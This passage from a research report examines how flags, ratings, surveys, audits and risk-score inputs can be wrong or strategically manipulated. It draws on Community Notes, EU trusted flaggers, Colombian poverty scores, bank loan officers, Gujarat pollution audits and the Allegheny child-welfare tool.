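Here μ is a baseline for all ratings, i_u is how lenient rater u is, and i_n is how helpful note n is. The last term is the match between the rater's viewpoint f_u and the note's slant f_n, which is positive when they lean the same way. The algorithm estimates all of these from the ratings alone, with no data on anyone's politics. Li and Bakker (2026) note in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that f_u closely tracks the political left-right spectrum in practice.

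The fitting procedure penalises large values, five times more heavily for helpfulness (i_n) than for viewpoint (f_n). Praise that a shared viewpoint could explain therefore adds little to a note's helpfulness score. The basic rule is to publish a note if i_n is above 0.4 and f_n is between −0.5 and 0.5.

Suppose 80 left-leaning raters (viewpoint −1) and 20 right-leaning raters (viewpoint +1) rate two notes. The baseline is 0.17, the value for X's real data. For simplicity, all raters are equally lenient and the example omits the penalty.

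| Note | Helpful, left | Helpful, right | Helpful, all | i_n | f_n | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80% | 0.33 | −0.5 | No |
| B | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80% | 0.63 | 0 | Yes |

For note A, the formula must give 1 for people on the left (0.17 + 0.33 + 0.5) and 0 for people on the right (0.17 + 0.33 − 0.5). A majority vote would treat the two notes alike. The formula partly corrects for reporters who share errors, because 80 people with the same politics no longer count as 80 independent witnesses, but it doesn't help when people on the left and right make the same mistake.

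Truong and colleagues cite figures showing that X published 8.3% of proposed notes between January 2021 and January 2025, after an average delay of 26 hours. Speed matters most in a crisis, but ISD's *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) reports that, for Hurricanes Helene and Milton, only 10% of a sample of widely shared false claims got a visible note, after an average of 46 hours.

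### Notes written by AI

These delays mostly predate AI-written notes, which X has allowed since September 2025. Miller and colleagues, who work for X's parent company, report that the number of notes published per day has since risen by 86%. In June 2026, the company's own AI writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of published notes.

Li and Bakker, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. X published 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones. But AI writers could only start once enough users had flagged a post, so their notes tended to arrive later and received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes. The publication formula gives lower scores to notes with few ratings.

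When Li and Bakker compared individual ratings instead, the AI did better. Neutral and left-leaning raters scored its notes about 0.10 higher than human notes on the scale from 0 to 1, while right-leaning raters scored them about 0.01 higher. When the same person rated both an AI note and a human note on a post, 71% of comparisons were ties, 16% favoured the AI and 13% favoured the human. Critical raters called AI notes unnecessary more often than human notes (37% compared with 26%), often because the AI had taken a joke or an opinion literally. A similar AI writer might well misread the joking post about the councillor.

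None of this evidence shows whether the notes are true. X's AI writer uses a model trained on past ratings to predict which notes people will find helpful and drops the rest, so its notes get good ratings partly because it selects for them. Miller and colleagues cite a check of notes on Covid-19 and vaccines that found 97% entirely accurate, but that check dates from 2024, before X had AI writers, and covers only one subject.

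### Reliability by official status

Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, a regulator instead decides who is reliable. An organisation applies to the authority in its country to become a *trusted flagger*. If the authority finds that it meets the law's criteria, platforms must give its notices priority (Cullen International, *Digital Services Act DSA implementation certification process for trusted flaggers*, 2024). A European Commission spokesperson listed the criteria for Euronews (2024) as expertise and competence, independence and diligence, accuracy and objectivity.

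Platforms review trusted flaggers' reports sooner but must still verify whether the content is illegal, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission seeks contributions on draft guidelines on trusted flaggers under DSA*. This is a sensible way to handle reports from people whose reliability is uncertain, because a mistaken report takes up a few minutes of a reviewer's time and delays other reports but doesn't lead to a wrongful removal.

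As of November 6, 2026, the EU had 90 trusted flaggers in 22 member states, according to *EU Border Agency Frontex Tests the Limits of Europe's Trusted Flagger Rules* (Jahangir, 2026). They include child protection hotlines, anti-discrimination groups, fact-checkers, copyright holders and private anti-piracy firms. Some have a financial interest in what they report, though their reports can still be accurate.

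Whether a government agency can become a trusted flagger depends on how independence is defined. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed a centre at Frontex, the EU's border agency, that would monitor social media for people-smuggling and seek trusted flagger status. A coalition of 28 rights organisations wants the plan withdrawn because it could weaken the law's safeguards against government overreach. The Commission's draft guidelines, as summarised by the Romanian regulator ANCOM (2026), stress independence from platforms. That criterion would not exclude a government agency, and a few public bodies already have the status.

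Official status is also a crude measure of reliability. It doesn't distinguish a flagger that is right 95% of the time from one that is right 70% of the time, or indicate how much illegal content either one misses.

### Coordinated mass reporting

Reliability scores offer little protection against groups like the networks in Vietnam and Pakistan that mass-reported their targets, because each member may have an ordinary record. Suppose 1% of posts break a rule, and a typical user flags 20% of those posts and 10% of the rest. One flag then doubles the odds of a violation. If ten people flag the same post and the system treats their flags as independent, it multiplies the odds by 2^10, or 1,024, and the estimated probability rises from 1% to 91%. If all ten acted on one person's instruction, the right estimate is nearer 2%.

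The usual response to coordinated flagging is to treat accounts as a single source if they repeatedly flag the same posts at the same time. People also organise to report pages that do break the rules, so coordination alone doesn't prove bad faith. A platform can use a burst of linked flags to send a post to a reviewer sooner, without removing the post automatically.

Community Notes makes fake accounts harder to use by requiring contributors to have six months of activity, a verified phone number and a clean record, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026). These requirements don't stop real people from organising. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes* describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note as unhelpful. The note became public about three hours after the post and lost that status after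 about a day. The timing doesn't prove that the campaign caused this, but the Tow Center, a journalism research group, found at least twenty similar appeals by that channel and another.

AI-written notes may be easier to suppress. X's AI note writer withdraws notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings, so a few hostile early raters might be able to get a note withdrawn.

### Good records used for bad ends

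A patient attacker can build a high reliability score with accurate reports and then use it to get false ones believed. Suppose a user with 98 correct reports out of 100 then files ten deliberately false ones. The simple rule, which adds one imaginary true report and one imaginary false report to the user's record, still gives a reliability of 88%. A version that multiplies the weight of older reports by 0.98 with each new report would give about 80%. Neither score falls fast enough to protect the ten people whose posts were falsely reported.

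Truong and colleagues simulated something similar using X's published code, with 10,750 raters and 20,000 notes. Some raters marked down helpful notes with one slant and rated everything else honestly. When these raters made up about 20% of all raters, almost no helpful notes with that slant got through, while other notes were hardly affected. When raters were polarised and rated mostly their own side's notes or mostly the other side's, as few as 5% dishonest raters could be enough to suppress the targeted notes.

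X has a filter that drops raters whose ratings match the final verdicts on notes less than two-thirds of the time. Someone whose honest ratings match 90% of the time could lie about a quarter of all notes and still pass. Enough dishonest raters also change the verdicts, so their own ratings start to look accurate.

The simulation spreads raters over notes at random, but a real campaign can concentrate on one note. The human-written notes in Li and Bakker's study had a median of 51 ratings, so about ten people could supply 20% of the ratings on a typical note. The simulation may so understate the danger to a single note. On the other hand, its raters and notes are invented, and it suppressed 30% to 40% of helpful notes even with no attackers.

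Surprise checks are a better defence than more sophisticated scoring. If experts check a random 10% of even the best reporters' flags, they have a 65% chance of catching at least one of ten lies and a 96% chance of catching at least one of thirty. Keeping separate scores for separate subjects also helps, because it stops people from earning trust by reporting spam and then using it when they report politicians. The European Commission's *Trusted flaggers under DSA* says that guidelines due by the end of 2026 will cover misuse and how regulators can revoke trusted flagger status.

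### Valid reports that look unusual

Suppose only a small community recognises a new slur. Its members flag posts that contain it, but other users see nothing wrong and a reviewer rejects the flags. Any method that measures reliability by agreement will rate these members as less reliable, so their later flags will get less attention, even on subjects where anyone would agree with them. Community Notes has a related weakness because it places everyone on a single line of opinion. Truong and colleagues point out that real differences also follow race, gender, age and class.

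*Detecting Fake News on Social Media* (Chai, Shi and colleagues, 2024) suggests giving users more credit for being right about stories that fool most people. This would reward the community, but only if the right answer comes from outside the crowd. If the majority decides what is right, the rule will mark these users wrong when they know more than the majority. The platform needs reviewers who know the dialect to check some of the rejected flags. Official trusted flagger status can also help, because an anti-discrimination group that has it gets priority whether or not ordinary users agree with it.

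### Flags that follow an AI label

Platforms increasingly label posts with an AI's verdict, such as "possibly false". If users see the label before they flag, the platform may count its own output as public confirmation. Suppose true and false stories are equally common and the AI is right 75% of the time. It labels a story false, and ten users, each 60% accurate alone, agree. The probability that the story is false is 99.4% if the users judged it independently of the label, but still 75% if they just followed the label.

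Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments*, work out when this should happen. Each user in their model has a private impression and sees both the AI's label and the judgments of earlier users. If the AI is at least as accurate as a private impression, a rational first user follows the label whatever her own impression. The next user learns nothing new from her judgment and faces the same choice, so all the users end up agreeing with the AI, whether it is right or wrong.

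If the AI is less accurate than that, users can still correct it. When users' private impressions are right 70% of the time, the crowd in the model ends up right in 62% of cases where the AI is wrong, but wrong in 11% of cases where the AI is right. If the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, complete deference to the AI is better only when the AI is right more than about 84.5% of the time.

Real people defer less than the model predicts. Lu and colleagues reanalysed an experiment with 480 sequences of 11 people judging news stories. The AI was right 75% of the time and unaided participants about 51.5%, so participants should have followed the AI. On average, they gave the AI's label about half the weight of their own impression, though a minority followed it outright. The label still carried as much weight as 3.5 other people's judgments when participants saw it after forming an impression,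 and 6.1 when they saw it before.

This suggests asking users for their own judgment before showing them the label. Lu and colleagues also found in simulations that the crowd was more informative when different users saw independent AI verdicts. A platform should at least record whether each flagger had seen a label, and hide labels from a small random sample of users so that their flags are independent of the labels.

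Community Notes has a version of this problem. Of the posts with a published note, 42% have only AI-written notes, which Miller and colleagues take as a sign that people saw no need for another. An AI note may also discourage people from investigating for themselves. To settle this, X would have to withhold AI notes from some posts at random. Since February 2026, contributors have also helped revise notes drafted by Grok, as *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes, so some of them may be rating notes they helped revise.

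### The need for independently checked samples

A platform can't tell from the flags its reviewers uphold how many violations its users miss. Suppose users flag 10,000 of a million posts and 3,000 of those break the rules. If 0.1% of the unflagged posts also break the rules, users caught 75% of all violations. If 1% do, they caught only 23%. The flags are the same in both cases, so reviewers have to check a random sample of unflagged posts to tell which case holds. Measuring a 1% rate to within 0.2 percentage points takes a sample of about 9,500 posts.

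Removal counts don't measure how much abuse users encounter. Facebook (2019) gave the example of an attacker who creates a hundred million fake accounts that the company deletes immediately. The removal count would be high even though no user ever saw the accounts. Facebook preferred to estimate prevalence, the share of active accounts that are fake.

Checking only the posts that an algorithm selects introduces its own bias. Experts are more likely to check a post if a user has flagged it, so Detective can overrate that user's sensitivity, like the hospital that tested mainly the patients its nurse had flagged. Checking a random sample of posts avoids this bias if the reviewers can't see who flagged what. If they can, they may defer to the trusted reporters whose reliability they are supposed to measure.

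## Evidence from surveyors, auditors and health workers

People who collect information for a living may want a particular decision, just as people who coordinate false flags do, because what they record can affect a bonus, the next contract or whether a neighbour gets help. Three field studies measured how this changes what they write. The records fed a poverty score, a bank's credit rating and a regulator's pollution checks, and none of the studies involved a language model.

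### Errors around a known cut-off

Suppose the household programme supports families who score 47 or less on a poverty index. Near that line, 1,000 families truly qualify and 1,000 narrowly don't. If surveyors make random mistakes that put 20% of each group on the wrong side, the programme turns away 200 families it should help and accepts 200 it shouldn't. It still accepts the right number of families, and when a family near the line is recorded as qualifying, the record is correct 80% of the time.

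Now suppose the surveyors learn where the line is and feel sorry for families who just miss it. They pass every qualifying family and alter the answers of half the others so that those families pass too. The programme accepts 1,500 families, and a result of "qualifies" is correct only 67% of the time. Sensitivity to poverty has risen from 80% to 100%, and specificity has fallen from 80% to 50%. A second surveyor with the same sympathies would alter the same answers, so agreement between the two would be weak evidence that the answers were accurate.

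False scores also pile up just below the cutoff and leave a gap just above it, because nobody needs to alter the answers of a family that scores 20, and getting a family that scores 80 below the cutoff would take many false answers. A surveyor's average error rate over all families would hide this pattern.

### Poverty scores in Colombia

*Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) found an unusual number of scores at or just below the eligibility cutoff in Colombia's Census of the Poor. Between 1994 and 2003, municipalities sent interviewers door to door in poorer neighbourhoods. A computer program turned each family's answers about housing, utilities, education and household members into a score from 0 to 100. Urban families needed a score of 47 or less to get subsidised health insurance.

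The government gave municipal officials the formula sometime after July 1997. From 1998, the number of people at each score dropped sharply just above 47, and the drop grew over the following years. Camacho and Conover also applied the formula to household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which nobody had anything to gain, and found no such drop. A recession in 1999 may have made more families poor, but it can't explain a drop at exactly 47.

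The interviewers may not have been to blame. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day. They all had a score of 31 and the same answers on schooling, earnings and possessions, and their records named the same supervisor, coordinator and data entry person. This suggests that someone changed or invented the answers centrally. The drop at 47 was also larger where the previous mayoral election had been close, but only among interviews from the six months before an election, which is consistent with politicians trading eligibility for votes. A system that scored each interviewer's reliability could have given low scores to interviewers whose records someone else had altered. In the country of Georgia, by contrast, McConnell and Millán-Quijano (2024) study a cluster of scores at a welfare cut-off and attribute it to the households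 themselves.

Camacho and Conover estimate that about three million people had their scores changed. They acknowledge that some of these people may have needed help, in which case the false score led to a better decision than the true one would have. For its second census, which began in 2003, Colombia wrote a new formula and kept it secret. The secrecy makes cheating harder, but it also stops honest families from checking their scores.

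### Loan officers who tried again

The Colombian data show the final answers but not who changed them or when. A large European bank had a fuller record because one little-used risk management system kept every version of each loan application. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) used these records to study 242,011 applications from 2008 to 2010.

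The bank's software rated each applicant from 1 (best) to 24, using data such as income and debts, and rejected anyone whose rating was worse than a cut-off. Loan officers couldn't override a rejection, but they could change the data and ask for a new rating. Their bonus was worth up to 25% of their salary and depended on the volume and terms of their loans, not on whether customers repaid.

In one case, an officer entered debts of €23,000 and a monthly income of €1,900, and the software rejected the application. The officer raised the income to €1,950 and cut the debts to €10,000, and the application passed. The officer then tried debts of €19,000, but the application failed, so the officer went back to €10,000 and booked the loan.

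On January 1, 2009, the bank tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11 but left the officers' sales targets unchanged. The extra attempts then shifted to the new cut-off.

| Period | Worst rating accepted | Average attempts if the first rating just passed | Average attempts if it just failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to December 2008 | 14 | 2.09 | 3.23 |
| January 2009 to June 2010 | 11 | 1.93 | 2.76 |

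Default rates suggest that officers were doing more than looking harder for typing errors when a customer failed. Corrections alone should have left the data at least as accurate as the original. But among loans approved at exactly the new cut-off, 10.1% of those with more than two attempts defaulted within a year, compared with 7.8% of those with one or two. Under the old cut-off, the figures were 12.2% and 7.1%. At ratings safely above the cut-off, the number of attempts made no significant difference. Default rates were also higher when officers spent less time on each attempt. The later change in a rating did not help to predict defaults, although the first rating did.

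The bank's official systems kept only the last version and discarded the more informative one. According to *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020), the incentives behind this manipulation reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

Incentives can also lead reporters to ignore bad news without falsifying anything. In *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*, Agarwal and Ben-David (2014) studied a controlled experiment in which a bank paid some loan officers by volume. These officers made 31% more loans, and the default rate rose by 24%, although the approved borrowers looked no different on paper. Agarwal and Ben-David conclude that officers overlooked unfavourable information that wasn't in the recorded data. A model of default based on the bank's data lost its predictive power. An AI system could fail in the same way after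 a change in staff pay, even if its code and the typical values in every field stayed the same.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must submit an audit every year, and they normally choose and pay their own auditors. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator to test a reformed system, randomly assigning about half of 473 plants to it for two years.

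At the other plants, the audits were close to useless. Auditors reported that 73% of plants emitted particulates, an air pollutant, at between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. Independent engineers who took measurements soon afterwards found only 19% in that range. Auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit and the engineers found 59%, so the auditors reported at most about 12% of violations. Many auditors had probably not measured at all. Plants paid around 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant.

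The reform had four parts:

- *Random assignment.* Plants had to use the auditor they were given, so they couldn't shop for a lenient one or dismiss one who reported a violation.
- *Fixed pay from a central pool.* Auditors received 45,000 rupees per plant whatever they found, which covered the cost of measuring and left a small profit.
- *Back-checks.* Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
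- *Pay for accuracy.* In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings were closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Each part depends on the others. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher pay and still accept a bribe. With back-checks but no random assignment, auditors could still win business by being known as lenient. If auditors were randomly assigned but paid the old price, they couldn't afford to take the measurements. Back-checks also deter false readings only if auditors who are caught lose enough. If one reading in five is checked, an auditor who is caught must lose more than five times what a false reading earns.

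Near the end of the second year, the engineers checked plants in both groups. Across all pollutants, the shares over the limit were approximately as follows.

| System | Over the limit according to auditors | Over the limit according to back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Plant chooses and pays | 16% | 44% |
| Reformed | 33% | 39% |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants covered by the reform. A reporter's reliability therefore depends partly on the arrangement they work under. A hospital or survey programme that changes what staff gain from their reports should discard the staff's old reliability scores, or at least give them much less weight.

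The factories also responded, and their average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the comparison group, mostly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. Part of this difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11.

The trial can't show which part of the reform mattered most, because every reformed plant got the whole package and the sample was too small to split further. Reported pollution at reformed plants rose by 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began, which hints that the pay mattered. But the researchers had also shown each auditor how the formula scored their first-year readings, so feedback may explain part of the rise. Audit firms whose work at an ordinary plant had recently been back-checked also reported more accurately at such plants, which suggests that checks help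 on their own.

Separate evidence for reassignment comes from a bank that regularly moved its loan officers to new borrowers. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008), in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, found that officers who expected to hand over a borrower reported more bad news and were more accurate. Admitting a problem did less damage to an officer's career than having a successor expose it.

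### What carries over to AI systems

These distortions happen before the software runs, so they could affect a language model as easily as a points formula. They require a reporter who cares about the outcome and has some idea of which inputs lead to it. A triage nurse isn't paid more when a patient is rated urgent, but she might overstate a frightened man's pain to get him seen sooner. The three studies can't show how often people distort inputs without personal gain, because their reporters, or the officials above them, had money, contracts or votes at stake.

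A language model has no published formula, but a reporter can learn what works by trial and error if the system shows its recommendation immediately and accepts new entries. A reporter can also change the wording without changing any facts, so a back-check of the facts would find nothing wrong. But a model whose answers vary from run to run, or change with each update, is harder to game than a fixed cut-off.

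A hospital could withhold the system's recommendation until the nurse has signed off her observations. She should still be able to correct them afterwards, since most corrections are presumably honest, but the system should keep both versions and record which came first.

### Spotting invented records

Programmes that can't afford to revisit every house look for suspicious patterns in the data. Camacho and Conover looked for families whose four component scores exactly matched those of another family in the same municipality and month. They calculated what share of each month's families had such a match, and flagged the months in which that share was above the 80th percentile. This picked out about 415,000 people, 97% of whom scored below the cut-off, compared with about 50% in a national survey.

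Nobody revisited these families, so the method's error rate is unknown, but the scores give a rough upper limit on the share of flagged people who were honest. Only 3% of the flagged people scored above the cut-off. If every invented record scored below it, and half of the honest families flagged by accident scored above it, as in the national sample, then at most 6% of the flagged people were honest. But honest families with matching answers probably live mostly in poor districts with identical housing. If 90% of them scored below the cut-off, up to 30% of the flagged people could have been honest.

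Timing is another clue. No municipality can properly interview 45,000 people in a day, but most cases are much less obvious. Suppose 50 of a programme's 1,000 surveyors invent interviews, and a test based on speed and repeated answers catches 40 of them. If the test also flags 5% of the honest surveyors, about 48 people, then more than half of those flagged are honest.

The honest people a statistical check flags will be the unusual ones, such as an experienced surveyor who works fast, one whose whole district is a single housing estate, or one who takes notes on paper and types them up in the evening. The Rwandan clinics where a nurse typed in measurements from the reception desk could easily have failed a timing test. A cluster of readings just below a cut-off doesn't prove that any particular person cheated either. In Gujarat, 19% of the ordinary plants really were just under the particulate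 limit, so up to a quarter of the auditors' readings in that band may have been true.

The programme should therefore respond to a flag by revisiting the houses, not by dismissing the surveyor. Revisiting some houses covered by unflagged surveyors as well would reveal the test's error rate. The programme also shouldn't publish the exact rule, because that would give surveyors another cut-off to game. A surveyor who knows that interviews under ten minutes look suspicious can leave the form open for eleven.

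### The workers' side

Developers tend to blame bad data on the people who collect it. For *The Deskilling of Domain Expertise in AI Development*, Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan (2022) interviewed 68 developers who built AI for places with few resources. The developers described field experts, such as farmers and radiologists, as corrupt, lazy or non-compliant, and tried to improve the data by disciplining them. Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan argue that this treatment reduces skilled people to data collectors, and that developers should involve them in designing both the dataset and the model.

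An earlier study, *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021), describes the conditions behind some of the bad data, based on interviews with 53 AI practitioners in India, the United States, and East and West Africa. Of these practitioners, 92% had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which an early problem with data causes growing trouble later. In one case, patrollers disputed the locations where an Indian team's model predicted poachers would strike. Most past attacks had never been entered in the data, so following the predictions could have sent patrols to the wrong places and left poachers unchecked elsewhere.

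About a third of the practitioners described cascades that arose from conflicting rewards. Projects often asked nurses, patrollers and farmers to collect data as extra work, without adequate pay. One founder recalled a community health worker in India who had once collected good data but stopped bothering because the salary was 3,000 rupees a month either way. Workers often didn't know what the data was for. In another Indian project, 25% to 30% of doctors' recordings were too short to use, and the team had to explain to the doctors why length mattered.

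In a few cases, field workers who were either unpaid or paid per task made up data. High payments sometimes led workers to collect too many samples of one kind, which skewed the data. Training was rare, but one practitioner said that showing field partners live indicators of data quality made them more careful.

Both studies interviewed developers, so they report the workers' views second-hand. For example, the researchers heard the health worker's complaint from the founder of a company that wanted the data. In a thesis, Thakkar (2024) also studied the collectors and described data collection as part of their everyday work. The managers who aggregate the data use it to meet reporting requirements, while developers try to make it fit their own purposes.

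Some entries are also judgement calls, like the tone of the flagged post. *The Datafication of Care in Public Homelessness Services* (2025) describes how frontline workers interpret uncertain information about clients before they enter it in a database. Many North American cities use such data in models that predict who will become homeless, and the developers may never learn about those judgements. Even specialists may disagree about what good data is. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026) cites interviews with ten people who worked on datasets at one organisation. They considered quality a priority but had no shared definition of it.

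### Overwork or strategy

The interviews suggest that poor records often come from too much work, bad tools and a lack of feedback. These problems can't explain the main results of the incentive studies. Overworked people may make many errors, but overwork wouldn't make those errors follow a bank's cut-off when it moved from 14 to 11, or gather below 47 only after officials received a formula. A lack of skill also can't explain why the same audit firms reported differently at two groups of plants.

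But the Gujarat study partly supports the workers' case. The old price didn't cover the cost of the job. Some plants were also far cleaner than their auditors reported, and an auditor who only wanted to please a client would have had no reason to overstate its pollution. Duflo and colleagues suggest that reporting a value just under the limit was cheaper than measuring. The junior nurse did much the same when she entered a breathing rate of 18. At the European bank, managers added to the pressure by keeping sales targets the same while shrinking the pool of eligible customers.

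Better pay was probably necessary in Gujarat, but it wasn't enough. Audit firms that worked under both systems earned extra income from the reformed plants but still reported less pollution at the ordinary ones.

An organisation can look for signs of each cause in its own records. Errors that favour one side of a cut-off, and shift when the cut-off changes, suggest that somebody gains from them. Blanks, rounded numbers and copied values that become more common on busy shifts point to a lack of time or equipment. Both causes can be present at once, and errors made by overworked staff can look strategic if "normal" is the quickest thing to enter.

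When supervisors count blank entries, staff have a reason to fill them with invented values, as some health workers in Rwanda appear to have done. Repeating a sample of the measurements removes that reason, and sharing the results with staff gives them the feedback that many field workers lack.

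## Whether people at the point of decision notice bad inputs

Back-checks like those in Gujarat find false records days or weeks later. An *overseer*, a person who checks the system's recommendation and can override it, may be able to act sooner and stop a bad input from causing a bad decision. A software fault at a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania offers rare evidence of whether overseers do this in practice.

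### The Allegheny risk score

When someone calls Allegheny County's hotline about suspected abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether the county should investigate. From August 2016, the worker also saw a risk score. Software calculated the score from county records on everyone connected with the call, including earlier welfare cases, public benefits, criminal justice and behavioural health. One model estimated each child's chance of being placed outside the home, and another estimated the chance of a further call about the child. The software converted each estimate to a score from 1 to 20 and displayed the highest score across both models and all the children.

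If any child's placement score was 18 or more, the screen labelled the case a "mandatory" investigation, but the worker could still close it with a supervisor's approval.

The fault was in the database queries that fetched the records. They often returned zero when the true value was higher, so the model's inputs could show no history for a family with a long one. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared two scores for each case: the *shown* score, which the worker saw, and the *assessed* score, which the model gives with the right inputs. The paper used only cases in which the worker was free to decide.

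In 2022 the same researchers, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, published a reanalysis under the same main title. It covers 10,946 cases from the tool's first 17 months. The shown score was too low in 53% of them, too high in 24% and correct in 22%. Most of the errors were small, but many affected the label.

| | Label shown | Label not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Label should have appeared | 891 | 1,958 |
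| Label should not have appeared | 41 | 8,056 |

More than two-thirds of the labels that should have appeared were missing, while false labels were rare.

### Decisions on wrong scores

Workers' decisions depended on more than the score on the screen. Among cases with a shown score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose risk the score understated and about 30% of the others. The county then accepted more than half of the investigated families in the understated group for services, compared with 15% of the others, which suggests that the extra investigations were justified. Workers were also about equally likely to investigate cases that should have carried the mandatory label whether or not the label appeared, even when the shown placement score was more than 12 points too low.

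Workers had not just ignored the tool. After it arrived, the investigation rate for cases that deserved the label rose from 58% to 71%.

Staff corrected overstated scores much less than understated ones. Outside the highest range, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear difference between cases with overstated scores and cases with correct ones. In *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) controlled for the type of case and compared cases with the same shown score. They estimated that understated cases were 12 percentage points more likely to be investigated than correctly scored ones, while overstated cases were under 4 points less likely. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that staff may find it easier to spot a score that is too low, or may care more about missing an endangered child than about investigating a family needlessly.

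Judges in Maryland showed the opposite pattern when people had miscalculated the sentences that guidelines recommended. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, earlier research found that, for violent offences, judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient but discount those that were mistakenly harsh. Perhaps overseers mainly catch errors that go against what they were already inclined to do. If so, a hospital can't assume that doctors who catch under-triage will also catch over-triage.

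The results for the mandatory label are harder to interpret. Workers investigated 66% of all cases that showed it, but 57% of those that showed it by mistake. This gap is only weak evidence that workers partly corrected for the mistakes, because the reanalysis counted just 41 mistaken labels and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 71%. The gap also overstates any correction, because cases with a mistaken label were less risky on average. Workers might have investigated fewer of them even if the label had influenced every decision.

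A better comparison is with similar cases that had no label. In the reanalysis, cases with a mistaken label had about 2.4 times the odds of being investigated, though the result did not meet the researchers' standard for statistical significance. Families investigated after a mistaken label were also less likely to need services. Fogliato and colleagues see this as a hint of *automation bias*, the tendency to follow automated advice even when available information contradicts it. Needing a supervisor's approval may have discouraged workers from closing these cases, even if they doubted the label.

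### Correcting a decision without finding the cause

A call worker could appear to correct understated scores without ever seeing them. If she covered the score, she would still listen to the caller, read the family's file and investigate the cases that worried her. Cases with understated scores are riskier than they look on the screen, so she would investigate them more often than other cases with the same displayed score.

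Real workers did respond to the scores, so they did not always behave like her. But the pattern shows only that they used other information, not that they recognised any particular score as wrong. Fogliato and colleagues also found that the fault did not affect cases at random. Even among cases with the same assessed score, families whose shown score was too low were more likely to need services. Something in the call or the file may have made these cases more worrying, regardless of the score shown.

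The workers do not seem to have identified the cause. Cheng and Chouldechova report that the fault lasted until February 2019, two and a half years after the launch, and that call workers were unaware of it. They could have looked up the correct values in the databases, but the tool showed only a score, so they had no indication of which values to check.

An earlier fault was easier to see. For the first four months, the tool displayed a score of 0 for newborns, which isn't on the scale, whereas a 9 that should have been a 14 looks like any other score. The county fixed the newborn error by December 2016, though its visibility may not be the only reason it was fixed sooner.

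A surprising score can also have causes other than bad inputs. The county later dropped the model that predicted further calls because a family could score high for reasons other than serious maltreatment, according to its human services department's *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024). Some workers who overrode a score may therefore have been correcting a model error and others an input error, and we can't tell which from their decisions alone.

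A fault in the scores can make workers look biased to an auditor who doesn't know about it. At the same shown score, workers were 3.5 percentage points more likely to investigate a referral about Black children than one about white children. When Cheng and Chouldechova adjusted for whether the shown score was too high or too low, the gap shrank to 0.2 points, because the fault had affected the two groups differently. Whether the workers were biased isn't settled, though, because Fogliato and colleagues found a racial gap among cases with the same assessed score, both before and after the tool was introduced.

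Workers did not need long experience to correct scores that were too low. Many had learned the job before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether newer staff would do as well. Cheng and Chouldechova compared 11 senior workers with 16 who had started after the launch and 49 temporary staff. When a score was too low, all three groups raised their investigation rates by about 14 to 15 percentage points. The newer permanent staff followed the score slightly more closely than senior staff. Each extra point in the score raised their chance of investigating by 1.1 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for senior staff.

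### When the report itself is wrong

The Allegheny fault arose between good records and the model, so workers still had two unaffected sources of information, the caller's account and the original files. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider access to these sources a key reason for the good results. *Better Together?* (2025), a field trial with hundreds of child protection workers, also supports human oversight. It reports that oversight can make decisions both more efficient and fairer, and notes that people may have information that an algorithm lacks.

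The coughing man's case is different because the nurse wrote 18 without counting, so the chart, the model's input and the doctor's screen all contain the same wrong number. If she had counted 26 breaths and the software had passed on a zero, a doctor who opened the chart would have seen the 26. By the data processing inequality, neither the doctor nor the model can get more information about the man's breathing from the chart than it contains, so the doctor has to walk to the waiting room, ask the daughter or look at a monitor.

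The Allegheny result therefore applies to faults such as failed queries, lost attachments and values in the wrong field, as long as overseers have access to the originals and time to look at them. It is much weaker evidence about omissions, invented measurements and misleading wording. One smaller source of wrong scores did resemble a reporting error, because information about the adults in a case, including who the alleged perpetrator was, could change as the case developed. But De-Arteaga and colleagues thought this had little effect on the scores.

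### How workers explain a score away

Transcripts of caseworkers' discussions show how overseers reason when a score surprises them. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied recorded team meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, covering 207 reports of maltreatment. Each team read the family's history and the new report and discussed what to do. Teams assigned to use a risk-scoring tool in a trial then looked at its score, which ranged from 1 to 20. The tool used 460 pieces of information from past records but nothing from the new report.

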